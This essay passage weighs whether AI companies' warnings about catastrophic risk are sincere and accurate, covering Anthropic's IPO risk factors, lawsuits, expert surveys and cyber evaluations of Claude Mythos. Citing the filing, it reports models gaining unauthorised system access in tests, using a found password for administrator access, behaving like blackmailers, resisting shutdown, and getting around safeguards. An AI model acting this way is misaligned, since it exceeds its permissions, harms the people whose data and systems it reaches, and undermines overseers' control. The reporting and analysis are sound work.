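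- If the company does the research and finds harm, hiding it would cost $8.5 billion on average and disclosing it would cost $5 billion, so the company discloses. Before it knows the result, its expected loss is half of $5 billion, or $2.5 billion.
- If the company does no research and the product is harmful, a court might still hold that it should have known. At a 10% chance of that, the expected loss is 50% × 10% × $17 billion, or $0.85 billion.

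The company saves money by not doing the research. Catching more companies that hide their findings would not change this, because this company already plans to disclose anything it finds. It would do the research only if the chance of being punished for ignorance rose above 29%. Penalties that fall only on companies with incriminating documents can therefore discourage research.

Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) applies a related idea to cheap talk. It modifies Crawford and Sobel's model so that the sender chooses how much to learn and pays for the information. A company that can only say "low" or "high" has little reason to buy a precise measurement.

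Real companies do study their products, because research also helps them sell more and fix faults. Meta did a great deal of research, but its lawyers discouraged some questions about children in virtual reality, according to the two former researchers who testified in 2025. Béjar testified in August 2026 that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to users under 13 (ABC News, *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids*, 2026). Meta's memo on 11-year-olds suggests that the company knew at least something about these users.

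### The tobacco companies' "Frank Statement"

In December 1953, the press reported experiments in which Ernst Wynder and his colleagues painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice, and many of the mice developed cancer. On 4 January 1954, the main American cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote, "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health," and promised to pay for research into smoking and health through a new industry committee.

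The assurance was cheap talk. The promise to pay for studies failed Spence's test, although it looked like a costly signal because a company that expected bad results would seem to have little reason to fund them. The industry kept control of the committee, which spent much of its money on questions other than whether cigarettes cause disease, so a company that knew its product was deadly could pay for the research as easily as an innocent one.

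In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She also found that they had an understanding not to do certain kinds of biological research in their own laboratories. R.J. Reynolds had closed its animal laboratory in 1970.

The Meta employee's comparison of Project Mercury to tobacco fairly describes the incentive to keep quiet, but the evidence that cigarettes kill is far stronger than any evidence that Instagram does harm. The comparison is also of limited use in judging AI companies' warnings, because cigarette makers denied a danger that outsiders had found.

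### What the law punishes

In American product law, failure-to-warn claims can force a manufacturer to pay damages even if it did not know of the danger. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. This gives companies less reason to stay ignorant, but only up to a point. A court can ask what an expert would have known from published science. If only the company has the data needed for a study, there may be no published science, and the plaintiff will have trouble showing what the study would have found.

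Courts rarely punish a maker for warning too much, but a missing warning may cost it millions. Adding an unnecessary warning to a label costs almost nothing, so cautious lawyers add more. Customers then have trouble telling which warnings matter.

Securities law creates a similar incentive. A company that sells shares to the American public must list its risk factors, the things that could harm its business. If it leaves an important risk out of the document for its first public sale of shares, buyers can sue without proving that it meant to deceive them. Listing a risk also lets a company point to the warning when an optimistic forecast turns out wrong. Since 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, has required a summary from any company whose risk factors run to more than 15 pages, to discourage very long lists.

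A company that discloses a risk can still be sued for describing it as a mere possibility when it has already happened. In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that people could improperly obtain or misuse its users' data, and that this might damage its business. It had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had done that. Shareholders sued, and in 2023 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let them go ahead because such a warning can mislead investors. The ruling did not decide whether Facebook had committed fraud. The Supreme Court agreed to review it but dismissed the case in November 2024 without a decision.

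### Anthropic's risk factors

Anthropic published the filing for its initial public offering (IPO) on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counts 69,800 words of risk factors, about four and a half times the 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing.

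The length is weak evidence of how dangerous AI is. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, came second in Mills's comparison with 50,400 words, though few people expect quantum computers to threaten humanity. Many of Anthropic's pages cover ordinary business problems, such as keeping key staff or paying for computing power that customers may not need.

In the carefully worded sentence that made headlines, Anthropic wrote that concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if it lacked appropriate safeguards (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). The company claimed only that some people are worried, which would be true even if they were wrong, and it gave no probability. Amodei has been much bolder elsewhere, putting the chance that AI destroys humanity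 at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Other passages describe things that have already happened, and these are better evidence:

- Four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to get administrator access, then changed settings and opened a person's private information.
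- AI models, including Anthropic's own, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, and have tried to resist being shut down.
- Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons.
- Its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

The last item states the past event before the future risk, as the Facebook ruling would suggest. If Anthropic had invented or exaggerated any of these facts, investors and the organisations involved could have challenged them. Anthropic also said in the filing that it had found no evidence that the models involved in the break-ins pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That assurance is harder for outsiders to check.

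The law makes a company less likely to hide a risk from investors, and does much less to stop it from exaggerating one. Investors who lose money can sue over a danger that the company left out or played down, but they have little to sue over if it listed a danger that never arrived. This weakens an argument by The State of AI, a commentary site, that the legal setting also makes the warning about humanity more credible. The site contrasts a prospectus, which is a statement made under legal liability, with Anthropic's talk of existential risk, which it says was useful as branding and required little of the company.

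The law does not dictate the wording, however, so Anthropic had some choice. SpaceX, which also builds AI, went public in June 2026 under the same rules, and Mills describes Anthropic as the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes. But Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had been warning about catastrophe for years, and leaving the subject out of the prospectus would have invited the accusation that the company told the public one thing and investors another. The filing mostly repeats his earlier warnings in legal form, so anyone who has already taken those into account should not count it as a second, independent warning.

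The warnings do not seem to have put investors off. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the shares opened on 19 November at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. Everyone had been able to read the warnings for more than three weeks by then, so the jump shows only that the company and its banks had set the offer price below what investors were willing to pay. It does not show that the warnings raised the price, and the shares might have been worth more or less without them.

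Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that the filing treats harm to the public only as a possible cost to Anthropic. He compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he had compiled with Oxfam, and found that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills among workers who depend on AI. He proposes that Anthropic publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm AI could do to everyone else.

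This is more a criticism of securities law than of Anthropic, which wrote the document the law requires. It still matters to anyone who reads the risk factors as a guide to what AI might do. If a harm falls on people who cannot sue and never reaches the newspapers, it may cost shareholders nothing, and a company can then lawfully leave it out, however serious it is. Chakravorti also notes that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against the public interest. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects.

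### Warnings as evidence against the company

Anthropic listed its own candour among the risk factors it disclosed to investors. It said that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti points out, and litigation followed 17 days later. It also warned that its position on safety could bring "political backlash", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

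On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California court. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups' lead lawyer, Matthew Platkin, was New Jersey's attorney general when the state sued Meta over harm to young people.

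Much of the case relies on the companies' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites an update to Anthropic's prospectus from two days earlier, in which the company said the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong," the groups wrote. They accuse the companies of carrying on despite the danger, whereas the states had accused Meta of hiding the danger of its products.

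A warning offers little defence against that accusation. It can protect a manufacturer against a claim by a customer who read the label and took the risk anyway, but a person whose hospital is disabled by a rogue AI agent never bought the product or accepted its dangers. Saying less would not have kept a company out of the case. The groups also sued Meta, and quoted Zuckerberg's much milder comment that superhuman AI raises safety concerns.

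By Spence's reasoning, whether legal risk makes warnings more credible depends on which companies bear more of it. A company that truly expects a disaster should also expect lawyers to quote its warnings afterwards as proof that it knew. One that warns only for effect has less to fear from such a trial because it expects no disaster. The risk of a trial after a disaster therefore discourages sincere warnings more than insincere ones. The November lawsuit is different because the groups filed it without waiting for a catastrophe, so it imposes costs on both kinds of company. The court has not yet ruled on it.

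Companies that act on their warnings together face a different legal risk. In September 2026, after several AI leaders had backed a slowdown in AI development, an antitrust lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating one that could harm paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). All four companies also face a separate lawsuit for refusing to stop AI development.

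## Are AI companies' warnings sincere, or are they marketing and lobbying?

Advocacy groups now quote AI companies' warnings in court as proof that the companies knew of the danger. Many commentators nevertheless think the companies issue these warnings to make the technology look powerful, to win favourable rules, or to draw attention away from harm that AI already does. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in October 2026 that all three explanations are "clearly false". His evidence counts strongly against deliberate deception but much less against the possibility that company leaders believe their warnings and also profit from them.

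### Danger as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts and spreads exaggerated claims by a technology's makers about its power. He was thinking mainly of academics and journalists. For instance, a critic who warns that a social network can steer its users' votes supports the network's claim to advertisers that it can influence its users.

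In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) applies the word to companies that criticise themselves. Jones complains that journalists repeat round numbers, such as a 10% chance of extinction, without asking for evidence, which gives the companies publicity that others would pay a lot for. Jones accepts that rogue AI could help build biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, and fears that exaggeration makes people take those risks less seriously.

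Serazio argues that the publicity might be worth having because investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and only an extraordinarily powerful technology could repay them. If people believe a machine could end civilisation, he suggests, they will also believe it can handle work emails. He thinks doomsday talk helps sell AI, "intentional or not", so his argument does not require anyone to lie. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), arguing that insiders who warn of extinction mean that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

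If danger attracted customers, companies would probably advertise it. Their commercials promise convenience instead. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs. Other commercials he describes suggest letting AI organise a book club or write a child's fan letter.

Polling also gives little sign that fear makes people like AI. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults. In that poll, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it would probably escape human control. These fears were common almost a year before the warnings of September 2026, so those warnings did not create them. A month after the warnings, Serazio still called AI "deeply unpopular". But 85% of the chatbot users in the YouGov poll found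 chatbots at least somewhat helpful, which suggests that companies can frighten people without losing them as customers.

Investors may react differently from customers, since they hope to own a share of the power that customers fear. The strong demand for Anthropic's shares in November does not show whether they do. Companies can evidently raise money without predicting catastrophe. Meta does so while its chief executive plays down the danger, and Alexander mentions that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A better test would give two groups of investors the same prospectus, with the passage on catastrophe removed for one group, and compare what they offered for the shares. Without such a test, the claim that warning of danger helps sell shares is plausible but unproven.

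### Danger as a case for regulation

Alexander considers regulatory capture the most popular of the cynical explanations. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some of its firms, shapes rules to serve its own interests. If a safety law cost every AI developer $20 million a year in testing and paperwork, a company with revenue of $40 billion would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half. The large company could gain from the law even if the law prevented no accidents, and public fear would help to get it passed.

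People who want opposite policies accuse AI companies of issuing warnings for marketing or lobbying. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to capture regulation at the expense of start-ups. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. Matthew Petti argues in Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) that fear of superintelligence is already making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands.

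Warnings that serve as marketing or lobbying can still be sincere. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral and commercial motives can support the same law, using the example of bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they could sell more when the legal shops were closed. The bootleggers' profits did not make the Baptists insincere, or settle whether the bans were good law. An AI company can play both parts, with leaders who fear the technology and lobbyists who prefer the version of a safety law that hurts rivals most.

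Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, sent Anthropic's Dario Amodei a letter on 5 October 2026. Critics of Anthropic could cite it, although its main complaint is different from theirs. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and wanted him to talk more about national security. Investors were discussing valuing Anthropic at nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times its revenue, and Moreno did not understand how the company could ask Americans for their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. His objection makes sense only if such warnings should deter investors, but Serazio thinks they attract them.

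People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulatory capture may also have interests at stake. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the claim that AI safety is a "psyop", a campaign of psychological manipulation, because they want AI left unregulated. Johnston acknowledges that well-funded groups promote the warnings too. Financial motives are therefore not a reason to dismiss only one side's argument.

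Whether a warning serves regulatory capture depends on the rule the company wants it to lead to. A law that exempts small developers would do little to protect the largest ones from competition. A complete halt to AI development would keep the leading companies ahead, but it would also stop them from selling the better models their investors are paying for. Companies also can't control how others use their warnings. The day after Coxon's posts, Senator Bernie Sanders said that the people building AI admit it could threaten humanity, and that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

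### Danger as a distraction

The remaining charge, as Alexander summarises it, is that newspaper coverage of extinction takes space away from plagiarism and water use. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this charge in *Scientific American* in 2023, when they accused corporate AI laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and criticises a *Nature* editorial from the same year that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". After Coxon's resignation, the science writer Philip Ball repeated the argument in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026).

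Experiments can test part of this claim, namely whether reading about catastrophe distracts people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks. If reading about catastrophe distracts people, the first group should have rated the immediate harms lower than the control group did.

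| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of existential risk | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | AI's capability to cause it: +0.28 | AI's capability to cause them: +0.18 |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in Britain | Capability not measured | Likelihood: +0.36; impact: −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | AI's capability to cause it: +0.25 | Capability: +0.12; likelihood: +0.07; impact: +0.11 |

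The capability ratings in the table use a scale from 1 to 5, and the others use a scale from 1 to 10. Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it. In the first experiment, it also made them rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if it distracted them from that harm.

Only one result supports the distraction argument, a fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments. At the usual 5% threshold, testing 69 effects that do not exist would produce three or four false positives on average, so they corrected for the number of tests, and the fall then narrowly missed the threshold. When they repeated the measurement with more people, they found a slight rise. Their figures for that last experiment imply a margin of error from a fall of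 about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which makes a fall as large as 0.42 unlikely.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about bias or misinformation. They cannot show the effect of months of coverage, and they do not measure how editors fill their pages or how regulators spend their budgets, which are the critics' main complaints. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open whether institutions are distracted.

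Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of catastrophe has drawn institutions' attention away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour, but placed its strongest duties on developers of very large models. Britain set up a government body, now called the AI Security Institute, to focus on extreme risks. These examples show what governments emphasised, but not what they would have done without the talk of catastrophe. They might have regulated present harms more strictly, or not regulated AI at all. The European Union's AI Act covers both very powerful models and the use of AI in hiring and lending, so adopting one kind of rule need not prevent the other.

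*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions each step of the argument that warnings of extinction distract from AI's present harms. One step holds that talk of extinction increased investment in AI. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry about extinction. The paper also finds that companies openly express concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands, which would be odd if they were trying to hide those harms. It takes more seriously the possibility that, by offering to regulate themselves, executives might hold back laws on present harms.

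### Are independent experts as worried?

Alexander's first piece of evidence is that AI experts outside the big companies are "just as concerned" as those inside. He relies on a survey led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 edition. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power. He adds that 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

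In the 2023 edition, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers and found that between 38% and 51% gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending partly on how the question was worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who were asked one version gave a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the mean higher because a minority gave very high figures.

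"Just as concerned" is therefore too strong. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. (Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) The survey question had no deadline and also included outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. A researcher could answer 10% to that question and still think Hubinger's figure is far too high.

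Worried researchers may also have been more willing to take part. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by sending an invitation that revealed little about the questions. The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk* shows that such an effect can be large. Audience members answered an adapted version of the question before a public discussion of the subject, and their mean estimate was 50.5%.

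Experts agree less when surveys let them choose among many risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 risks concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems were picked by 21.6%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so dangerous capabilities rank high without dominating. A newer survey found that more than half of AI researchers favour slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems (Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

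Alexander also names prominent individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for work that today's AI systems are built on. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, and Bengio, an academic, turned to activism the same year. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at about 50% (Irving 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

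Some of these witnesses are less independent than Alexander's argument requires. He presents Paul Christiano as someone who left OpenAI in 2021, but Christiano now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Alexander himself helped Kokotajlo write a widely read forecast of AI catastrophe. Karpf (2026) objects in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that nearly everyone in the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around blogs on reasoning and has worried about superintelligence for about twenty years. People who learned an argument from the same writers are not independent sources for it. This objection applies less to the survey, which reached thousands of researchers through their publications.

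On balance, the survey shows that AI companies did not invent the fear of extinction, contrary to Ball's suggestion in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that it is a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". The survey does not show that most experts share the companies' most alarming estimates.

### Company leaders who worried before they had companies

When Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, he did not work in the technology industry and had no AI product to advertise. Alexander also quotes a July 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, said he worked mainly on safety, feared an arms race in which companies neglected it, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international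 body resembling NATO. As Hedley remembered it, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company raise money and win.

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown closely resembles what he wanted nine years earlier, before Anthropic existed. This is strong evidence that his warnings are sincere rather than devised to support Anthropic's share price.

Sincere warnings from the heads of AI companies are weaker evidence of danger than they seem, because a founder's belief can be the reason he or she gets funded. Suppose 100 people want to start AI companies. Twenty believe that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous, and 80 expect a useful but ordinary tool. Investors looking for enormous returns fund half of the first group and a tenth of the second. Ten believers and eight others then run companies, so believers are 56% of the funded founders but only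 20% of those who sought funding. None of the founders has lied, and the investors may care only about the power, not the danger. But an outsider who counted the worried company heads would overestimate how common the worry is among people who know the field.

Nobody has measured how strongly investors select in this way, and some clearly back founders who are not worried. Altman's 2015 remark about the end of the world, which the advocacy groups quote in their lawsuit, shows how easily belief in AI's danger goes together with belief in its business potential. He added that in the meantime people would create great companies, and some months later he helped found OpenAI.

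### Would the supposed plots work?

Finally, Alexander argues that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". The warnings have hurt the companies in some ways. They have given lawyers material for a lawsuit, prompted a senator to scold Anthropic shortly before it sold shares, and helped another senator argue for banning the technology the companies hope to build. A company that wanted to distract journalists from plagiarism could have chosen a subject less likely to harm its business.

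But the warnings could still have been a publicity plan that went badly. Companies often misjudge publicity, and some of this damage appeared only after years of warnings that had done them little harm. The damage is also weaker evidence against some cynical explanations than others. A slowdown that binds every leading company could benefit them all, because each could spend less on racing the others. The subscribers who brought the antitrust suit in September made roughly this accusation. The damage therefore makes a purely cynical explanation less likely, but it doesn't show that the companies gain nothing.

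### Coxon and Hubinger

An employee who speaks personally has different reasons to exaggerate than a firm with a product to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they think a competitor would otherwise get there first.

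Coxon left the industry, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. If he did, his willingness to lose that money is evidence that his beliefs were sincere. But the sum is Alexander's guess, and employees who leave usually keep the shares they have already earned.

Coxon also wrote that many executives and senior researchers try to sound sensible in the press, but that he hears them express fear in private (Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026)). If he is right, the companies' public warnings understate what their leaders believe, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the companies exaggerate for publicity. Outsiders have only his word for the private conversations, although several current employees of AI companies publicly supported his account of how worried their colleagues are.

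Hubinger was one of them. Within a day he posted that Coxon was correct and that people at Anthropic "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and the company was not clearly on track to find one.

Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan is better evidence than his estimate that the chance of extinction is more than 10%. Anthropic sells itself as the most responsible of the leading AI companies, so admitting that it has no plan damages its reputation, unlike saying that its technology is powerful. Courts similarly give weight to statements that hurt the person who made them. Hubinger is also in a position to know whether Anthropic has a plan, because making one is his job. He has no comparable way of knowing the chance of extinction, since there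 are no past cases to count.

In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes the same distinction about Coxon. He defends Coxon against false stories about his career and accepts him as a witness to what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think, but not as an authority on whether they are right. Agreement among insiders is weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they share offices, read the same internal reports and were answering the same posts.

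### Why motive does not settle the question

Several prominent sceptics no longer accuse the companies of insincerity. Karpf, who studies political communication, writes that the insiders' alarm is more than marketing hype, but that their belief in it gives no one else a reason to believe it. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, accepts that OpenAI's hopes for a share sale may have influenced the company. But after talking to people connected with the companies, he concludes that futurist beliefs drive much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour. He expects more attacks like the one on Hugging Face, not extinction.

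Sincere fear does not always make people cautious. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes reasoning he finds common in AI companies: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it before anyone worse does. Buterin rejects this reasoning and criticises Alexander for defending a version of it. But it explains how someone can believe a warning, speed up AI development anyway and make a lot of money.

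All three sceptical accounts can therefore be true of sincere people, as long as they describe the warnings' effects and not the speakers' intentions. A frightened executive may still impress investors, help to pass a law that burdens smaller rivals, and take up newspaper space that would have gone to a story about biased software. Sincerity rules out only the versions in which executives privately think AI is safe, and there is good evidence against those versions.

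If a sceptic proved that Anthropic would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous, a listener should ignore the warnings but not conclude that AI is safe. The listener should rely instead on other evidence, such as experiments on AI systems and the judgement of researchers with nothing to sell. In the German report *KI-Horrorwarnungen sind die ideale Werbung für Techriesen*, Lohner (2026) calls the warnings ideal advertising for the tech giants and observes that they benefit the companies regardless of which risks are real. That benefit is therefore not evidence about whether the risks are real.

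## Have AI companies' earlier warnings proved accurate?

Some of the AI companies' warnings are now old enough to check against events. So far, the companies have predicted their models' capabilities more accurately than the harm that would follow.

### How to score a warning

A warning's accuracy can be judged only if it specifies an event and a date or condition, and if people outside the company can check the result. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made a similar point after the extinction warnings of September 2026. "You need to be able to prove or disprove them," she said, in a remark collected by the AI Now Institute, a research group where she is chief AI scientist.

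Many of the AI companies' warnings are hard to prove wrong because the companies said only that something "could" happen. A probability is more useful, although a single event cannot prove a 20% forecast wrong. Forecasters therefore average scores over many predictions, often using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). If the event does not happen, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 90% forecast scores 0.81, with lower scores being better. AI companies have made too few dated forecasts with probabilities for anyone to calculate a meaningful average.

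| Warning | Event | Deadline | Who can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, February 2019 | People misuse machine-written text | None | Researchers who track misuse |
| Amodei on biology, July 2023 | AI enables many more people to carry out large-scale attacks | July 2025 to July 2026 | Scientists who run trials with volunteers |
| Amodei on jobs, May 2025 | Half of entry-level office jobs disappear | May 2026 to May 2030 | Government statisticians |
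| Anthropic on Mythos, April 2026 | Attacks become far easier if similar models spread without safeguards | None | Security firms and government testers |
| Amodei on agent swarms, September 2026 | A swarm takes over the internet with a botnet | March to September 2027 | Security researchers |

Warnings can also lead to precautions that prevent the predicted harm. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning of a major cyberattack within a year is well founded, and the year passes without one. The listener's estimate should fall to about 9% if precautions had a 10% chance of stopping the attack, but only to about 41% if they had a 70% chance.

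### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text in a matching style. Amodei, who worked there at the time, co-wrote the research paper. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and fake social media posts. It therefore published only a version less than a tenth the size of the full model, and said it was not sure this was the right decision.

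OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then two computer scientists from Brown University had built and published their own copy. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for a version half its size. OpenAI said in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

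OpenAI overestimated the danger of GPT-2 itself. The staged release may explain why little misuse was reported in the nine months before the full model came out, but it cannot explain why little was reported afterward, when anyone could download it.

Its list of dangers was more accurate for later models. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, counted 49 sites filled with AI-written articles in May 2023 and 1,271 two years later. In a 2024 experiment by Fred Heiding and colleagues with 101 volunteers, 54% of those who received phishing emails written entirely by AI clicked on the link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts. The rate for ordinary junk mail was 12%. Fake political campaigns gained less from AI. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert influence operations that had used its models and said that none had reached a meaningfully larger audience as a result.

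### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described the model as "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". Anthropic wrote that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, many of them critical, "in every major operating system ...".

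The company did not release the model to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair their products first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, this was because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model, and if a similar one were released without them, almost anyone would soon be able to exploit flawed software far more cheaply and easily.

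The announcement therefore included both a disclosure of flaws already found and a warning about attacks that might follow. Khlaaf objected to the disclosure within days. According to the AI Now Institute's *‘Safety first’ puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*, she pointed out that Anthropic had given no comparison with existing security tools and no false-alarm rate. She also said that withholding the model made the company look responsible while preventing experts from checking its claims.

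### What other testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute got access to Claude Mythos Preview and tested it on practice tasks that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden item. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

The institute also tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, but that a newer version did so in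 May in three of ten attempts and finished the first simulation in six of ten.

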